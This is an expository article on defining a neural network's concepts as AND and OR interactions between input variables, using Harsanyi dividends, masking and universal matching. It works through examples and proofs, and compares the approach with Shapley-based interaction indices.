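# Defining a neural network's concepts as interactions between input variables, and the guarantees such a definition needs

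## What does it mean to say that a neural network has learned a concept?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Engineers train it on examples, such as photographs labelled with their categories or text paired with the word that comes next, by changing the parameters in small steps until the outputs are close to the right answers. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how the trained network gets from an input to an output. Researchers in this field often use the word "concept" in their explanations. They might say that a network that recognises faces has learned the concept of a face, or that a network that reads English has learned that a "green hand" is a beginner.

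One line of research precisely defines a concept as a set of input parts, such as words or image patches, whose joint presence changes the network's output by a measurable amount. Most of the theory and evidence comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

### A fitted function without labels

Nothing inside a trained neural network is labelled as a concept, unlike in a graphical model, a statistical model whose designer names the variables ("rain", "wet road") and draws the links between them. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) argue against the widespread belief that a deep neural network (DNN), one with many layers of computation, only solves a fitting problem and never formulates symbolic concepts. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023), members of the same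 group, still found the claim that DNNs encode such concepts "too counter-intuitive" to accept without more tests. A network can classify every test photograph correctly whether or not anything in it corresponds to "face", so deciding whether it has learned that concept requires a criterion other than accuracy.

There is no generally accepted criterion for when a network has learned a concept. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* before adopting their own group's definition, and work from outside the group supports them. Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks usually use the word "feature" instead. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a feature may be a single neuron (one computing unit of the network), a direction in the space of the network's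 internal activity, or a component of a circuit, and this variety reflects disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that "feature" can mean either the vehicle, which is the thing inside the network that carries some information, or the content, which is what the information is about. Two researchers may therefore agree that a network has a feature for "red" while one means a neuron and the other means the colour.

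Choosing a method for extracting concepts does not settle which concepts a network has learned. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that many existing methods for extracting concepts from a network's internal activity do not reliably recover one canonical set. As a result, an intervention on "the same" concept can change the network in different ways.

Explainability research has paid little attention to definitions. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, since only 25 of the model's answers were checked by hand, with 88% agreement, but the gap is wide. When formal definitions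 are this rare, one precise enough to compute and to refute is worth having even if it turns out to be too narrow.

### Variables, outputs and masking

The Shanghai definition applies to one trained network and one input at a time. The analyst first splits the input into n input variables that they can keep or remove separately, and numbers them to form the set N = {1, 2, ..., n}. The variables may be words or phrases in a sentence, or square patches in a photograph. For three-dimensional objects, Li and Zhang use ShapeNet, a public collection of shapes in which a motorbike consists of about 2,500 points in space. They group the points into eight to ten named parts, such as the seat, the light and the front wheel, and treat each part as one variable.

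The analyst also reduces the network's output to one number, which the papers write as v. A classifier normally gives a probability for every category it knows. For classification the group usually takes the log-odds of the true category:

$$v(x) = \log \frac{p(y = y^{\text{truth}} \mid x)}{1 - p(y = y^{\text{truth}} \mid x)}$$

Here x is the input and p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 to about 2.2, and a probability of 0.99 to about 4.6. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the log-odds slightly more than the step from 0.5 to 0.9, because it multiplies the odds by eleven rather than nine. Log-odds suit a theory in which separate contributions have to add up, because they keep growing without limit as the probability approaches 1.

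The same formula works for a language model. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, replace the true category with the next token (a word or a piece of a word) that the model predicts from the preceding text. They also allow the analyst to use the logit, the raw score a classifier computes before converting scores into probabilities. The explanation covers only the number the analyst picks, so an explanation of the score for "dog" may not apply to the score for "cat".

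To find out what a variable contributes, the analyst takes it away and runs the network again. This is less simple than it sounds, because a network accepts only complete inputs and has no slot for a missing patch. The analyst must put something in the gap. The replacement is the baseline value, and it stands for the variable's absence. For any set T of variables to keep, the masked sample $x_T$ is

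$$(x_T)_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } i \in T \\ b_i & \text{if } i \notin T \end{cases}$$

where $b_i$ is the baseline value of variable i. The network's output on this sample is v(T). So v(N) is the output on the intact input, and v(∅) is the output when baseline values have replaced everything.

The way to mask an input variable depends on the data. Li and Zhang replace each variable with its average value for tables of numbers and photographs of faces, and with zero for handwritten digits. To mask part of a motorbike represented as a set of points, they move that part's points to the centre of the object. For text, Zhang and colleagues replace a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the network, with a fixed vector meant to carry no information. For photographs, they overwrite a block of the network's early-layer activity rather than the pixels themselves.

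All of these are conventions, and the measured concepts depend on them. It is also unclear whether the network's behaviour on altered inputs means anything. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts an attribution as valid only if training covered the altered inputs used to compute it.

Each variable is either kept or masked, so n variables give 2^n masked samples, counting the intact input. The sentence "he is a green hand" has five words and so 32 versions. Ten variables give 1,024 versions, and 25 give more than 33 million. Zhang and colleagues divide the network's early-layer feature map of a photograph into a five-by-five grid of blocks, and judge 25 variables intractable. In one analysis they merge neighbouring blocks until 13 variables remain, and elsewhere they select ten blocks and always leave the others unmasked. This is why experiments in this literature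 typically use about ten variables, even when the network's input has thousands of pixels.

The definition uses only the network's 2^n outputs, one for each masked sample, and no information about its neurons. Under this definition, two networks that give the same outputs on every masked sample of an input have the same concepts for that input, even if their internals are quite different.

### Players, coalitions and dividends

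Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies players who can form coalitions under binding agreements, also uses lists with one number for every subset of a group. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function that gives the worth of each coalition, meaning what its members can earn together. Zhang's group borrows only the mathematics of these games to describe the network's outputs. The input variables are the players, the unmasked variables form a coalition, and v(T) is the coalition's payoff.

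The most important calculation is the Harsanyi dividend, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. A coalition's dividend is what it earns minus the sum of the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The papers on neural networks cite Harsanyi (1963), *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, although Dehez (2017), *On Harsanyi dividends and asymmetric values*, traces the idea to Harsanyi's work in 1959.

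Suppose that Anna alone earns 10, Ben alone earns 20, and the two together earn 50. Their individual dividends are 10 and 20, so the pair's dividend is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20. Carl earns nothing alone and adds nothing when he works with only Anna or only Ben. If all three together earn 55, the trio's dividend is 55 − 10 − 20 − 20 = 5, the part of the earnings that requires all three.

Game theorists usually go on to divide each dividend equally among the coalition's members. This yields the Shapley value, a standard rule for fair shares that explainability researchers already used to score single input variables. The Shanghai group instead keeps the dividend whole, as a property of the set. That suits cases like "green hand", where the sense of "beginner" belongs to neither word and any division between them would be artificial. For a network's outputs, the dividend of a set S of variables is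 called its AND interaction, I(S).

In a cooperative game, an empty coalition earns nothing, but a network still produces some output, v(∅), when every variable is masked. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) subtract v(∅) from every output so that the fully masked input also has a value of zero. In other papers, the group keeps v(∅) and treats it as the effect of the empty set. The effects of all other sets are the same under both conventions.

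### Patterns of inference, human concepts and true causes

Anyone can compute the dividend from the masked outputs. Whether it should be called a concept is a separate question, and the group claims less in its more careful papers. Qihan Ren and colleagues call the definition of a network's concepts an open problem that involves cognitive science and neuroscience as well as mathematics. They set the cognitive side apart and ask only whether a relatively small set of primitive inference patterns can account for how the output changes as the input changes, not whether a person would recognise those patterns.

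A network's concepts can differ from a person's. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a small ball and a large ball in a picture, which a person finds equally easy to grasp. If pixels are the variables, however, the large ball is more complex for the network because it involves far more pixels, and the network has to check that they all have the same colour. In language, Zhang and colleagues describe interactions as roughly phrases that the network has learned for itself, which may not be the phrases a reader would mark. They concede that interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network does.

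Like the Shanghai work, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, does not require concepts to be understandable to humans. It defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and treats human interpretability as a property that only some concepts have. Moshkovitz and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of explanations, which they think have value only if the people who receive them can understand them and act on them. They mainly criticize methods that promise to be useful to someone, and largely exempt research that aims at scientific understanding of networks. That exemption covers much of the Shanghai work but not all of it, because Zhang and colleagues also hope that people will inspect and adjust a network's logic pattern by pattern, and for that purpose it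 matters a great deal whether those people can understand the patterns.

The review's word "reusable" is harder to justify. Dividends are computed from the masked versions of a single input, and any list of 2^n numbers, even random ones, has dividends that add back up to it. Li and Zhang acknowledge that I(S) might be only a mathematical transformation of the output, with no meaningful concept behind it. In their view, a network that really learned concepts should need few of them for any one input. The same concepts should recur in other inputs of the same category and in other networks trained for the same task, and each should push the output consistently towards one category. The definition alone does not guarantee these properties, so experiments have to test for them.

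A pattern of inference is also not a cause in the world. Jie Ren and colleagues use the term "causal patterns" only for the relation between the network's input and its output, not for any true causes that may lie behind the data. This restriction is sensible. For example, a classifier might be trained on photographs in which boats appear only on water. If masking the water lowers the log-odds for "boat", then water affects the network's output, and a faithful account of the network has to include it, even though water doesn't make anything a boat.

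Any definition has to specify what counts as one concept. In the phrase "sit down and take it easy", Jie Ren and colleagues count the set {take, it, easy} as one concept because the three words together mean "calm down". Under a definition based on neurons, a concept would instead be a unit inside the network. Defining concepts as sets of input variables ties each concept to its input. In a photograph of a cat, certain pixels form the head, but the pixels at the same positions in a photograph of a bus probably form no pattern and have almost no joint effect.

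A definition must also state when the concept is present. For an AND interaction, masking any one of the three words removes the effect entirely. Finally, the definition must state how much the concept contributes. This is the dividend, which is measured in the units of whichever output the analyst chose and can be negative. In a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, Qihan Ren and colleagues found that the light and the front wheel of a motorbike together usually raised the score for "motorbike", while the front wheel, the middle frame and the back frame together usually lowered it.

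## How does an interaction between input variables define a concept?

With Anna, Ben and Carl, finding the trio's dividend meant first finding the dividends of the smaller coalitions. One formula gives the same result directly from the network's outputs. For any set S of input variables, the AND interaction is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. |S| is the number of variables in S, which is the order of the interaction. The formula adds v(T) if T leaves out an even number of the variables in S and subtracts it if T leaves out an odd number. Some papers write the exponent as |T| − |S| instead of |S| − |T|, which gives the same signs. *INTER* (2025) does this when it applies the formula to models that answer questions about images.

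### From one variable to three

For a single variable, the formula compares two outputs, one with the variable unmasked and one with everything masked:

$$I(1) = v(1) - v(\emptyset)$$

For two variables, the interaction is what remains of v(12) after the analyst takes away the fully masked output and both single effects:

$$I(12) = v(12) - v(\emptyset) - I(1) - I(2) = v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\emptyset)$$

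The last term has a plus sign because v(12), v(1) and v(2) each include the fully masked output once. Subtracting v(1) and v(2) from v(12) removes it twice, so the last term adds it back.

Three variables need one more round of correction:

$$I(123) = v(123) - v(12) - v(13) - v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) - v(\emptyset)$$

Subtracting the three pairs removes each pair's interaction once, as it should. But variable 1 belongs to two of those pairs, so this removes its single effect twice, although v(123) contains it only once. Adding v(1) corrects this, and the same holds for variables 2 and 3. The fully masked output is also included once in v(123), subtracted three times with the pairs and added back three times with the single variables, so the final term subtracts the one remaining copy.

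The alternating signs also follow from defining an interaction as a difference between effects. The interaction of "green" and "hand" is the effect of unmasking "green" when "hand" is visible, minus the effect of unmasking "green" when "hand" is masked. Each variable added to the set introduces another such difference, in which outputs with the new variable unmasked keep their sign and outputs with it masked change sign. An output's sign therefore flips once for each variable in the set that is masked.

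Computing the interaction between k variables takes 2^k network outputs, half of them added and half subtracted. Ten variables require 1,024 outputs, and an error of 0.01 in each could shift the result by up to about 10.

### A worked example

Suppose a network scores whether a sentence describes a beginner, and its input is "he is a green hand". To keep the example small, let the input variables be "green" (1), "hand" (2) and "he" (3), with "is" and "a" always left unmasked. Similarly, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) mask only the words of a multiple-choice question and its options, not the surrounding prompt template.

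The outputs below are invented. The right-hand column follows from them by the formula.

| Unmasked variables | Output v | AND interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| hand | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| he | 0 | 0 |
| green, hand | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| green, he | 0.2 | 0 |
| hand, he | 0.1 | 0 |
| green, hand, he | 2.3 | 0 |

For "green" and "hand" together, the interaction is 2.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 2.0. For all three words, it is 2.3 − 2.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 − 0 = 0. The three words together produce the same output as "green hand", but their interaction is zero because "he" adds nothing to the output of the other two. A high output on a set of variables is therefore not enough to make that set a concept.

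To rebuild an output, the analyst adds up the interactions of every set that is fully unmasked. With "green" and "hand" unmasked, that gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.3. With "green" and "he" unmasked, it gives 0.2 + 0 + 0 = 0.2. With all three unmasked, the seven interactions add up to 2.3. Masking "hand" in the full sentence lowers the output by 2.1, of which 0.1 comes from the word itself and 2.0 from the phrase.

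### Why the effects add back up to the output

Rebuilding works for any network and any masked sample. This is the universal matching property:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N$$

Jie Ren and colleagues prove it in a few lines. Start with the right-hand side and replace each I(T) with its definition. Every output v(L) then appears once for each set T that contains L and lies within S. It has a plus sign if T has an even number of variables more than L, and a minus sign if that number is odd. Grouping the terms by output turns the right-hand side into

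$$\sum_{L \subseteq S} v(L) \sum_{T:\, L \subseteq T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}$$

Let k be the number of variables that are in S but not in L. A set T between the two consists of L plus some m of these k variables, and there are $\binom{k}{m}$ ways to choose them. The inner sum is therefore

$$\sum_{m=0}^{k} \binom{k}{m} (-1)^m = (1-1)^k$$

by the binomial theorem. This is 0 whenever k is at least 1, so every output v(L) with L smaller than S cancels. The only survivor is L = S, where k = 0 and the inner sum has a single term equal to 1. What remains is v(S).

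In the example, v(1) cancels out when we rebuild the output for "green hand", because it appears once with a plus sign in I(1) and once with a minus sign in I(12).

The proof does not depend on training, layers or language. Jie Ren and colleagues still measured how far the rebuilt outputs of small trained networks were from the real ones, and on a dataset of television news they found an average squared error of around 10⁻¹¹, which is computer rounding error. When they instead added up the Shapley values of the unmasked variables, the error for one of these networks was 125.5. Shapley values divide up the score of the intact input, and their sums over the unmasked variables need not match the scores of masked inputs. The comparison therefore illustrates the theorem but is not separate evidence about what networks learn.

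Subtracting v(∅) from every output does not change the effect of any non-empty set, because the constant appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign and so cancels. In their conference slides, Jie Ren and colleagues instead keep v(∅) as a separate constant and sum only over non-empty sets. Qin and colleagues also write the constant separately but print the sum over all sets, so their equation, read literally, counts v(∅) twice.

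Mathematicians call the step from outputs to effects a Möbius transform, and the step back to the outputs is the inverse transform (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*). The two lists of 2^n numbers contain the same information, so the effects are useful only if they are easier to read than the outputs.

### Boundary, trigger and effect

The formula makes the loose idea of a concept precise by giving it three parts. The first is a boundary, the set S, which specifies exactly which input variables the concept involves. Jie Ren and colleagues present this as an advantage of the definition. Every variable is either in S or outside it, and in the worked example, "he" is outside the concept "green hand".

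Such boundaries can be sharper than the ideas they are meant to capture. In the slides, the sentence "I think he is a green hand" has separate interactions for "green hand" and "a green hand". Most readers would call that one concept, but the definition has no rule for treating two overlapping sets as versions of the same concept. A boundary also cannot be finer than the variables. If the analyst had made "green hand" a single variable, the phrase would have appeared as an interaction of order one.

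The second part is the trigger, which equals 1 if every variable in S is unmasked and 0 otherwise. When the slides mask "green" in the same sentence, the interactions for "green hand", "is green" and "a green hand" switch off. Those for "I think", "I think he" and "he is" stay on and account for the remaining score. A word counts as "present" if the original word has not been masked. Replacing "green" with "blue" creates a different input, so the analyst has to compute all the interactions again.

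The third part is the effect I(S), a signed number. The same set can have a different effect when something outside it changes. Qin and colleagues asked a language model which of four animals does not lay eggs. When they changed the word "Answers" in the prompt template to "ANSWERS", the model switched from the correct option to a wrong one. The effect of the set {lay, eggs} barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} fell from 0.52 to −0.06, even though the words in both sets stayed the same. An interaction therefore describes how a network responds to a set of words in one context, which includes the parts of the input that the analyst never masks.

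A negative effect means that the variables, when present together, lower the score relative to what their smaller subsets would give. Jie Ren and colleagues found an example in a network that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The network rejected a correct sentence, and the pair {John, placed} had an effect of −3.92. They interpreted this as a flaw in what the network had learned, because the pair counted against the sentence regardless of the sentence's wider structure. An analyst who looked only for positive effects would have missed the likely source of the mistake, and the remaining effects would no longer add up to the output.

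An interaction can also be negative because its variables supply the same evidence. Suppose "novice" alone scores 2, "beginner" alone scores 2, and the two together still score 2. Their interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, although both words support the same answer. The negative number corrects for counting the same evidence twice. Later papers handle many such cases with OR interactions, which take effect when at least one of the variables is present.

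To test whether the method recovers effects of both signs, Jie Ren and colleagues applied it to functions whose structure they knew, such as

$$v(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2x_3 - x_3x_4x_5 + 5x_4x_6$$

where each variable is 0 or 1. When all six variables equal 1, the term −2x₂x₃ should appear as an interaction of −2 between variables 2 and 3. When x₃ is 0, masking it changes nothing, so only the effects 3 and 5 should remain. Across 100 functions with ten variables each, and 200 inputs per function, the recovered effects matched the true ones, with a similarity score of 1.00. That result was bound to occur if the code was correct, because for functions of this form the interactions are simply the coefficients.

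A harder test used networks trained to imitate known combinations of ANDs and ORs. The strongest interactions overlapped with the intended ones by 97% for one network design and 98% for another. The researchers note that a network isn't guaranteed to learn the intended rule, so part of the mismatch may come from the networks rather than the method.

### When is an interaction salient?

In a real network almost none of the 2^n effects will be exactly zero, and calling all of them concepts would make the word meaningless. The group therefore reserves it for salient interactions, those with a large absolute effect, whether positive or negative. How large is a matter of convention, and the papers differ:

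- Li and Zhang require an absolute effect above 5% of the largest one on that input.
- Qin and colleagues first rescale the absolute effects so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and then require more than 0.1.
- Zhang and colleagues, in their theoretical analysis, require an effect larger than a tolerance ε, which is also the largest error they allow between the simplified explanation and the network on any masked sample.

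These rules give different results even on the worked example. The largest effect there is 2.0, so Li and Zhang's cut-off is 0.1. "Green hand" and "green" pass, but "hand", at exactly 0.1, does not. On Qin and colleagues' scale, the effect of "green" shrinks to 0.1 and also fails, so "green hand" is the only concept left. With a tolerance of 0.05, all three would count.

With a relative cut-off, whether an interaction counts as a concept also depends on the effects of other interactions. If the effect of "green hand" doubled to 4.0, Li and Zhang's threshold would rise to 0.2 and "green" would stop being a concept, even though its own effect had not changed. Counts of concepts from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

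Jie Ren and colleagues start with all the interactions and remove them one at a time, rather than applying a fixed threshold. At each step, they choose the one whose removal adds least to the total squared error over all masked samples. They do not refit the remaining effects to compensate. Refitted values might match the outputs better, but they would no longer be dividends, and the researchers argue that they would lack a clear meaning.

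This procedure favours small sets. When the input variables are ten words, a single word is unmasked in 512 of the 1,024 masked samples, so removing its effect causes an error in half of them. A particular set of five words is fully unmasked in only 32. If the two effects are equally strong, the procedure removes the five-word set's effect first.

To report how much a shortened list explains, the same paper uses the ratio

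$$R_\Omega = \frac{\sum_{S \in \Omega} |I(S)|}{\sum_{S \in \Omega} |I(S)| + |\Delta|}$$

Here Ω is the list of retained interactions and Δ is the difference between the output on the intact input and the sum of the retained effects. Keeping only "green hand" in the worked example leaves 0.3 unexplained, so the ratio is 2.0 / 2.3, or 87%. For sentences and digits that the paper illustrates, the ratio is between about 96% and 99%. The ratio is lenient because Δ covers only the intact input. If an analyst discarded effects of +1 and −1, they would cancel in Δ and the ratio would not reflect the loss, though the squared error over all masked samples would.

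### From a list of interactions to a graph

Jie Ren and colleagues arrange the retained interactions in a graph with three layers. The bottom layer has one node $X_i$ for each input variable, with the value 1 if the variable is unmasked and 0 if it is masked. The middle layer has one node $C_S$ for each interaction, and the top layer is the output Y:

$$C_S = \prod_{i \in S} X_i, \qquad Y = \sum_{S \in \Omega} I(S)\, C_S$$

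The product equals 1 only when every variable in S is unmasked, which makes it the AND trigger. In the worked example, the middle layer has nodes for "green", "hand" and "green hand". Setting the bottom-layer node for the word "hand" to 0 switches off the "hand" and "green hand" nodes, and the output falls from 2.3 to 0.2.

The researchers treat this as a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each quantity depends on its causes. The model covers only how the network's input affects its output, not causes in the data. Masking the input is the only intervention the graph covers.

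Each input gets its own graph. The graph's middle layer does not represent the network's internal structure, so a node for "green hand" does not imply that a unit inside the network detects the phrase.

With dozens of interactions, the three-layer graph becomes hard to read. Because many of the interactions share variables, Jie Ren and colleagues rewrite the graph as an And-Or graph, a type of diagram that builds larger patterns out of smaller ones. If "it" and "easy" occur together in several interactions, the pair becomes its own node, and {take, it, easy} becomes "take" plus that node. The "Or" in the name is misleading because the top node adds up the effects of all the active patterns, so it is neither a logical OR nor an OR interaction.

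To decide which groups deserve a node, they apply the minimum description length principle, which prefers whichever description of the data takes the least information to write down. The total length has two parts:

$$L(g, M) = L(M) + L_M(g)$$

M is the set of available nodes (the input variables and any shared groups), and g is the graph. L(M) is the code length needed to describe M, and L_M(g) is the average code length needed to describe the interactions using M. Nodes in stronger interactions get shorter labels, as in any efficient code.

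In an invented example, the interactions {take, it, easy} and {down, it, easy} have equal strength. If each of the four words is a node, "it" and "easy" each account for a third of the total use and the other two words for a sixth each, so describing either interaction takes about 5.8 bits. If {it, easy} has its own node, that node accounts for half of the use and "take" and "down" for a quarter each, so describing either interaction takes 3 bits. The collection also takes fewer bits to describe, so "it" and "easy" are merged.

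The algorithm repeats this step, each time adding the group that shortens the description most per variable in the group. It stops when no group shortens the description further or when the best candidate occurs in only one interaction. Merging leaves every effect unchanged, so the And-Or graph gives the same outputs as the graph it replaces.

In one published example, Jie Ren and colleagues explain how a network recognised a handwritten 4. They divided the digit by hand into eight strokes or pieces of strokes, and the algorithm found five shared groups, including {2, 3} and the larger {1, 2, 3}. The resulting explanation is compact, but they acknowledge that the method is far from computationally efficient. Merging time grows only with the square of the number of retained interactions. Most of the computation happens earlier, when the network is run on all 2^n masked samples.

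## Which properties of the definition are proved, and what do they guarantee?

The formula turns the masked outputs of any function into a list of interactions, so the list alone is no evidence that a network has learned concepts. Researchers have to state in advance which properties interactions should have if they are concepts, and then prove or test that they have them.

### A theorem, a conditional theorem and an observation

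Qihan Ren and colleagues ask for three properties: universal matching, sparsity (few interactions are salient on any one input) and transferability (the salient ones recur in other inputs of the same category).

The paper calls universal matching, sparsity and transferability "axiomatic properties", but only universal matching is proved for every network. Sparsity is proved only for networks that meet three conditions: they have no interactions above a certain order, their confidence rises on average as more of the input is unmasked, and their confidence doesn't collapse on masked samples. A newer sparsity bound from Zhang and colleagues depends on how much positive and negative effects cancel out, which they measure in real networks rather than derive. Transferability is an experimental finding that Li and Zhang don't prove, and they acknowledge that a proof may not exist.

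### The seven axioms

Game theorists often justify a measure by its axioms, the conditions that they think any reasonable measure of that kind should meet. Jie Ren and colleagues prove that the AND interaction meets seven of them. In plain words, they are:

- **Efficiency.** All the effects together add up to the difference between the output on the intact input and the output on the fully masked one. This is universal matching applied to the intact input.
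- **Linearity.** If one network's output is the sum of two other networks' outputs on every masked sample, its effects are the sums of their effects.
- **Dummy.** If unmasking a variable always changes the output by the same amount, whatever else is visible, that variable has no interactions with others. In the "green hand" example, the word "he" always adds 0, so it interacts with nothing.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping one variable for another never changes the output, whichever other variables are visible, the two have equal effects in combination with the same partners.
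- **Anonymity.** Renumbering the variables changes no effect.
- **Recursion.** Adding a variable to a set gives an effect equal to the set's effect with the new variable visible, minus its effect with the new variable masked.
- **Interaction distribution.** If a function outputs c whenever all the variables in a set T are visible, and 0 otherwise, then T has the effect c and every other set has the effect 0.

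Of the proved properties, interaction distribution comes closest to what one would want from a concept detector. It guarantees that if a function consists of a single AND rule, the formula returns only that rule. Together with linearity, this means the method was bound to recover the known functions on which Jie Ren and colleagues tested it.

All seven axioms hold for any list of 2^n outputs, whether or not a trained network produced them, so they are not evidence that a network has learned anything. They do rule out flawed scoring methods, such as one whose scores depend on how the analyst numbered the words. Jie Ren and colleagues say that the axioms demonstrate the "trustworthiness" of the effects, which is fair if it means that the arithmetic is sound.

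The axioms also apply to the table of outputs, and they carry over to the network only if the masking is suitable. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows this for variables that a function ignores. If the analyst fills the masked positions with values drawn at random, without regard to the visible variables, an ignored variable has no effect. If the analyst instead draws values that usually accompany the visible ones, an ignored variable can have an effect, because unmasking it changes the values drawn for the other masked positions. The fixed baseline values in the Shanghai papers avoid this problem, because masking or unmasking an ignored variable leaves the other inputs unchanged and so can't change the output.

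### What the effects are unique relative to

Jie Ren and colleagues also prove that no other assignment of effects satisfies universal matching. The reason is easy to see if one works up from small sets to large ones. The empty set's effect has to be v(∅). For any larger set S, once the effects of its smaller subsets are known, the matching equation contains a single unknown:

$$I(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} I(T)$$

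Each effect therefore has only one possible value. Qihan Ren and colleagues also credit this result to *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, by the game theorists Roubens and Grabisch (1999). The proofs of such theorems take only a few lines, so readers can check them for themselves.

The effects are unique only after the analyst fixes the input variables, the baseline values and the output v. Jie Ren and colleagues point out that the matching error is zero whatever baseline values the analyst uses. They treat this as a convenience because it lets them shorten the list of interactions by adjusting the baselines. It also means that zero error doesn't help the analyst decide which baseline, and therefore which list of concepts, is right.

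Uniqueness also depends on the AND trigger. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, consider the alternative that an effect counts when at least one variable is visible. Matching then becomes

$$v(T) = I_{\text{OR}}(\emptyset) + \sum_{S \cap T \neq \emptyset} I_{\text{OR}}(S)$$

and they prove that this too has exactly one solution. For a non-empty set S it is

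$$I_{\text{OR}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L)$$

where N∖L is the set of all variables except those in L.

On the "green hand" outputs, this gives 2.2 for "green", 2.1 for "hand" and −2.0 for the pair, where the AND effects were 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0. The new effects match the network's outputs as well as the old ones. With only "green" visible, the triggered effects are 2.2 and −2.0, which add up to the correct 0.2. With both words visible, all three effects add up to 2.3. The network therefore has two exact explanations for the same input, each the only one of its kind, and the phrase's effect is positive in the first and negative in the second.

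The OR form is simpler for synonyms. For "novice" and "beginner", it needs a single effect of 2 for the pair, while the AND form needs three effects. This is a practical reason to use both kinds of interaction.

An explanation that combines AND and OR interactions is unique only once the analyst fixes how each network output is divided between the two types. Li and Zhang split every output into two parts, explain one with AND interactions and the other with OR interactions, and add the results. Qin and colleagues prove that the combined effects match the network on every masked sample, but this holds for every possible split, and the analyst can choose the split separately for each of the 2^n outputs. Li and Zhang choose the split that makes the sum of all absolute effects smallest, so a preference for short explanations determines it.

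Qihan Ren and colleagues use uniqueness to relate interactions to the Taylor series, which expresses a smooth function as a sum of products of its variables. They show that I(S) is the sum of all the terms that contain every variable in S and no others. For the function 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₁²x₂, with baseline values of 0 and both variables equal to 1, variable 1 has an effect of 3, variable 2 has none, and the pair has an effect of 2 + 1 = 3. The pair's effect is the sum of two different products, so an interaction shows which variables work together but not in what form.

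### Dividing the effects among single variables

The Shapley value φ(i) is the average amount that variable i adds to the output when the analyst unmasks all the variables one by one in random order. Universal matching links it directly to the interactions. If the variables in T are already visible, unmasking i changes the output by

$$v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} I(S \cup \{i\})$$

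because the effects that do not involve i appear in both outputs and cancel.

In any one order, then, variable i gets the whole of I(S ∪ {i}) if every variable in S comes before it, and none of it otherwise. Each of the |S| + 1 variables in S ∪ {i} is equally likely to come last, so i gets the effect with probability 1/(|S| + 1). Averaging over all orders gives

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{I(S \cup \{i\})}{|S|+1}$$

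The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members. This gives 0.2 + 2.0/2 = 1.2 for "green", 0.1 + 2.0/2 = 1.1 for "hand", and 0 for "he". Calculating the value for "green" directly gives the same result, because "green" adds 0.2 if it comes before "hand" and 2.2 if it comes after, which averages to 1.2. The three values add up to the full output of 2.3.

The interactions can't be recovered from the Shapley values, because a network that simply added 1.2 for "green" and 1.1 for "hand" would have the same Shapley values without having learned the phrase. The two networks would behave quite differently on masked samples, since the one that learned the phrase gives "green" alone a score of 0.2 and the one that adds scores gives it 1.2. Qihan Ren and colleagues report that other work from the group similarly rewrites fourteen methods for scoring single variables as different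 rules for dividing up interactions.

### Other ways to score sets of variables

Researchers outside the group have proposed indices that score sets of variables while keeping more of the spirit of the Shapley value. The oldest of these here is the Shapley interaction index of Roubens and Grabisch. They begin with linearity, dummy and symmetry, then add recursive axioms to single out an index that extends the Shapley value to sets. Written in terms of AND interactions, it is

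$$I^{\text{Sh}}(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus T} \frac{I(S \cup T)}{|S|+1}$$

The index treats T as a single player and gives it one player's share of every larger interaction that contains it. Because each interaction then counts towards many overlapping sets, the scores no longer add up to the output, which means the index does not satisfy efficiency.

Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal restored efficiency in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). The analyst chooses a maximum order k, and the index is

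$$I^{\text{ST}}(T) = \begin{cases} I(T) & |T| < k \\ \displaystyle\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus T} \binom{|S|+k}{k}^{-1} I(S \cup T) & |T| = k \\ 0 & |T| > k \end{cases}$$

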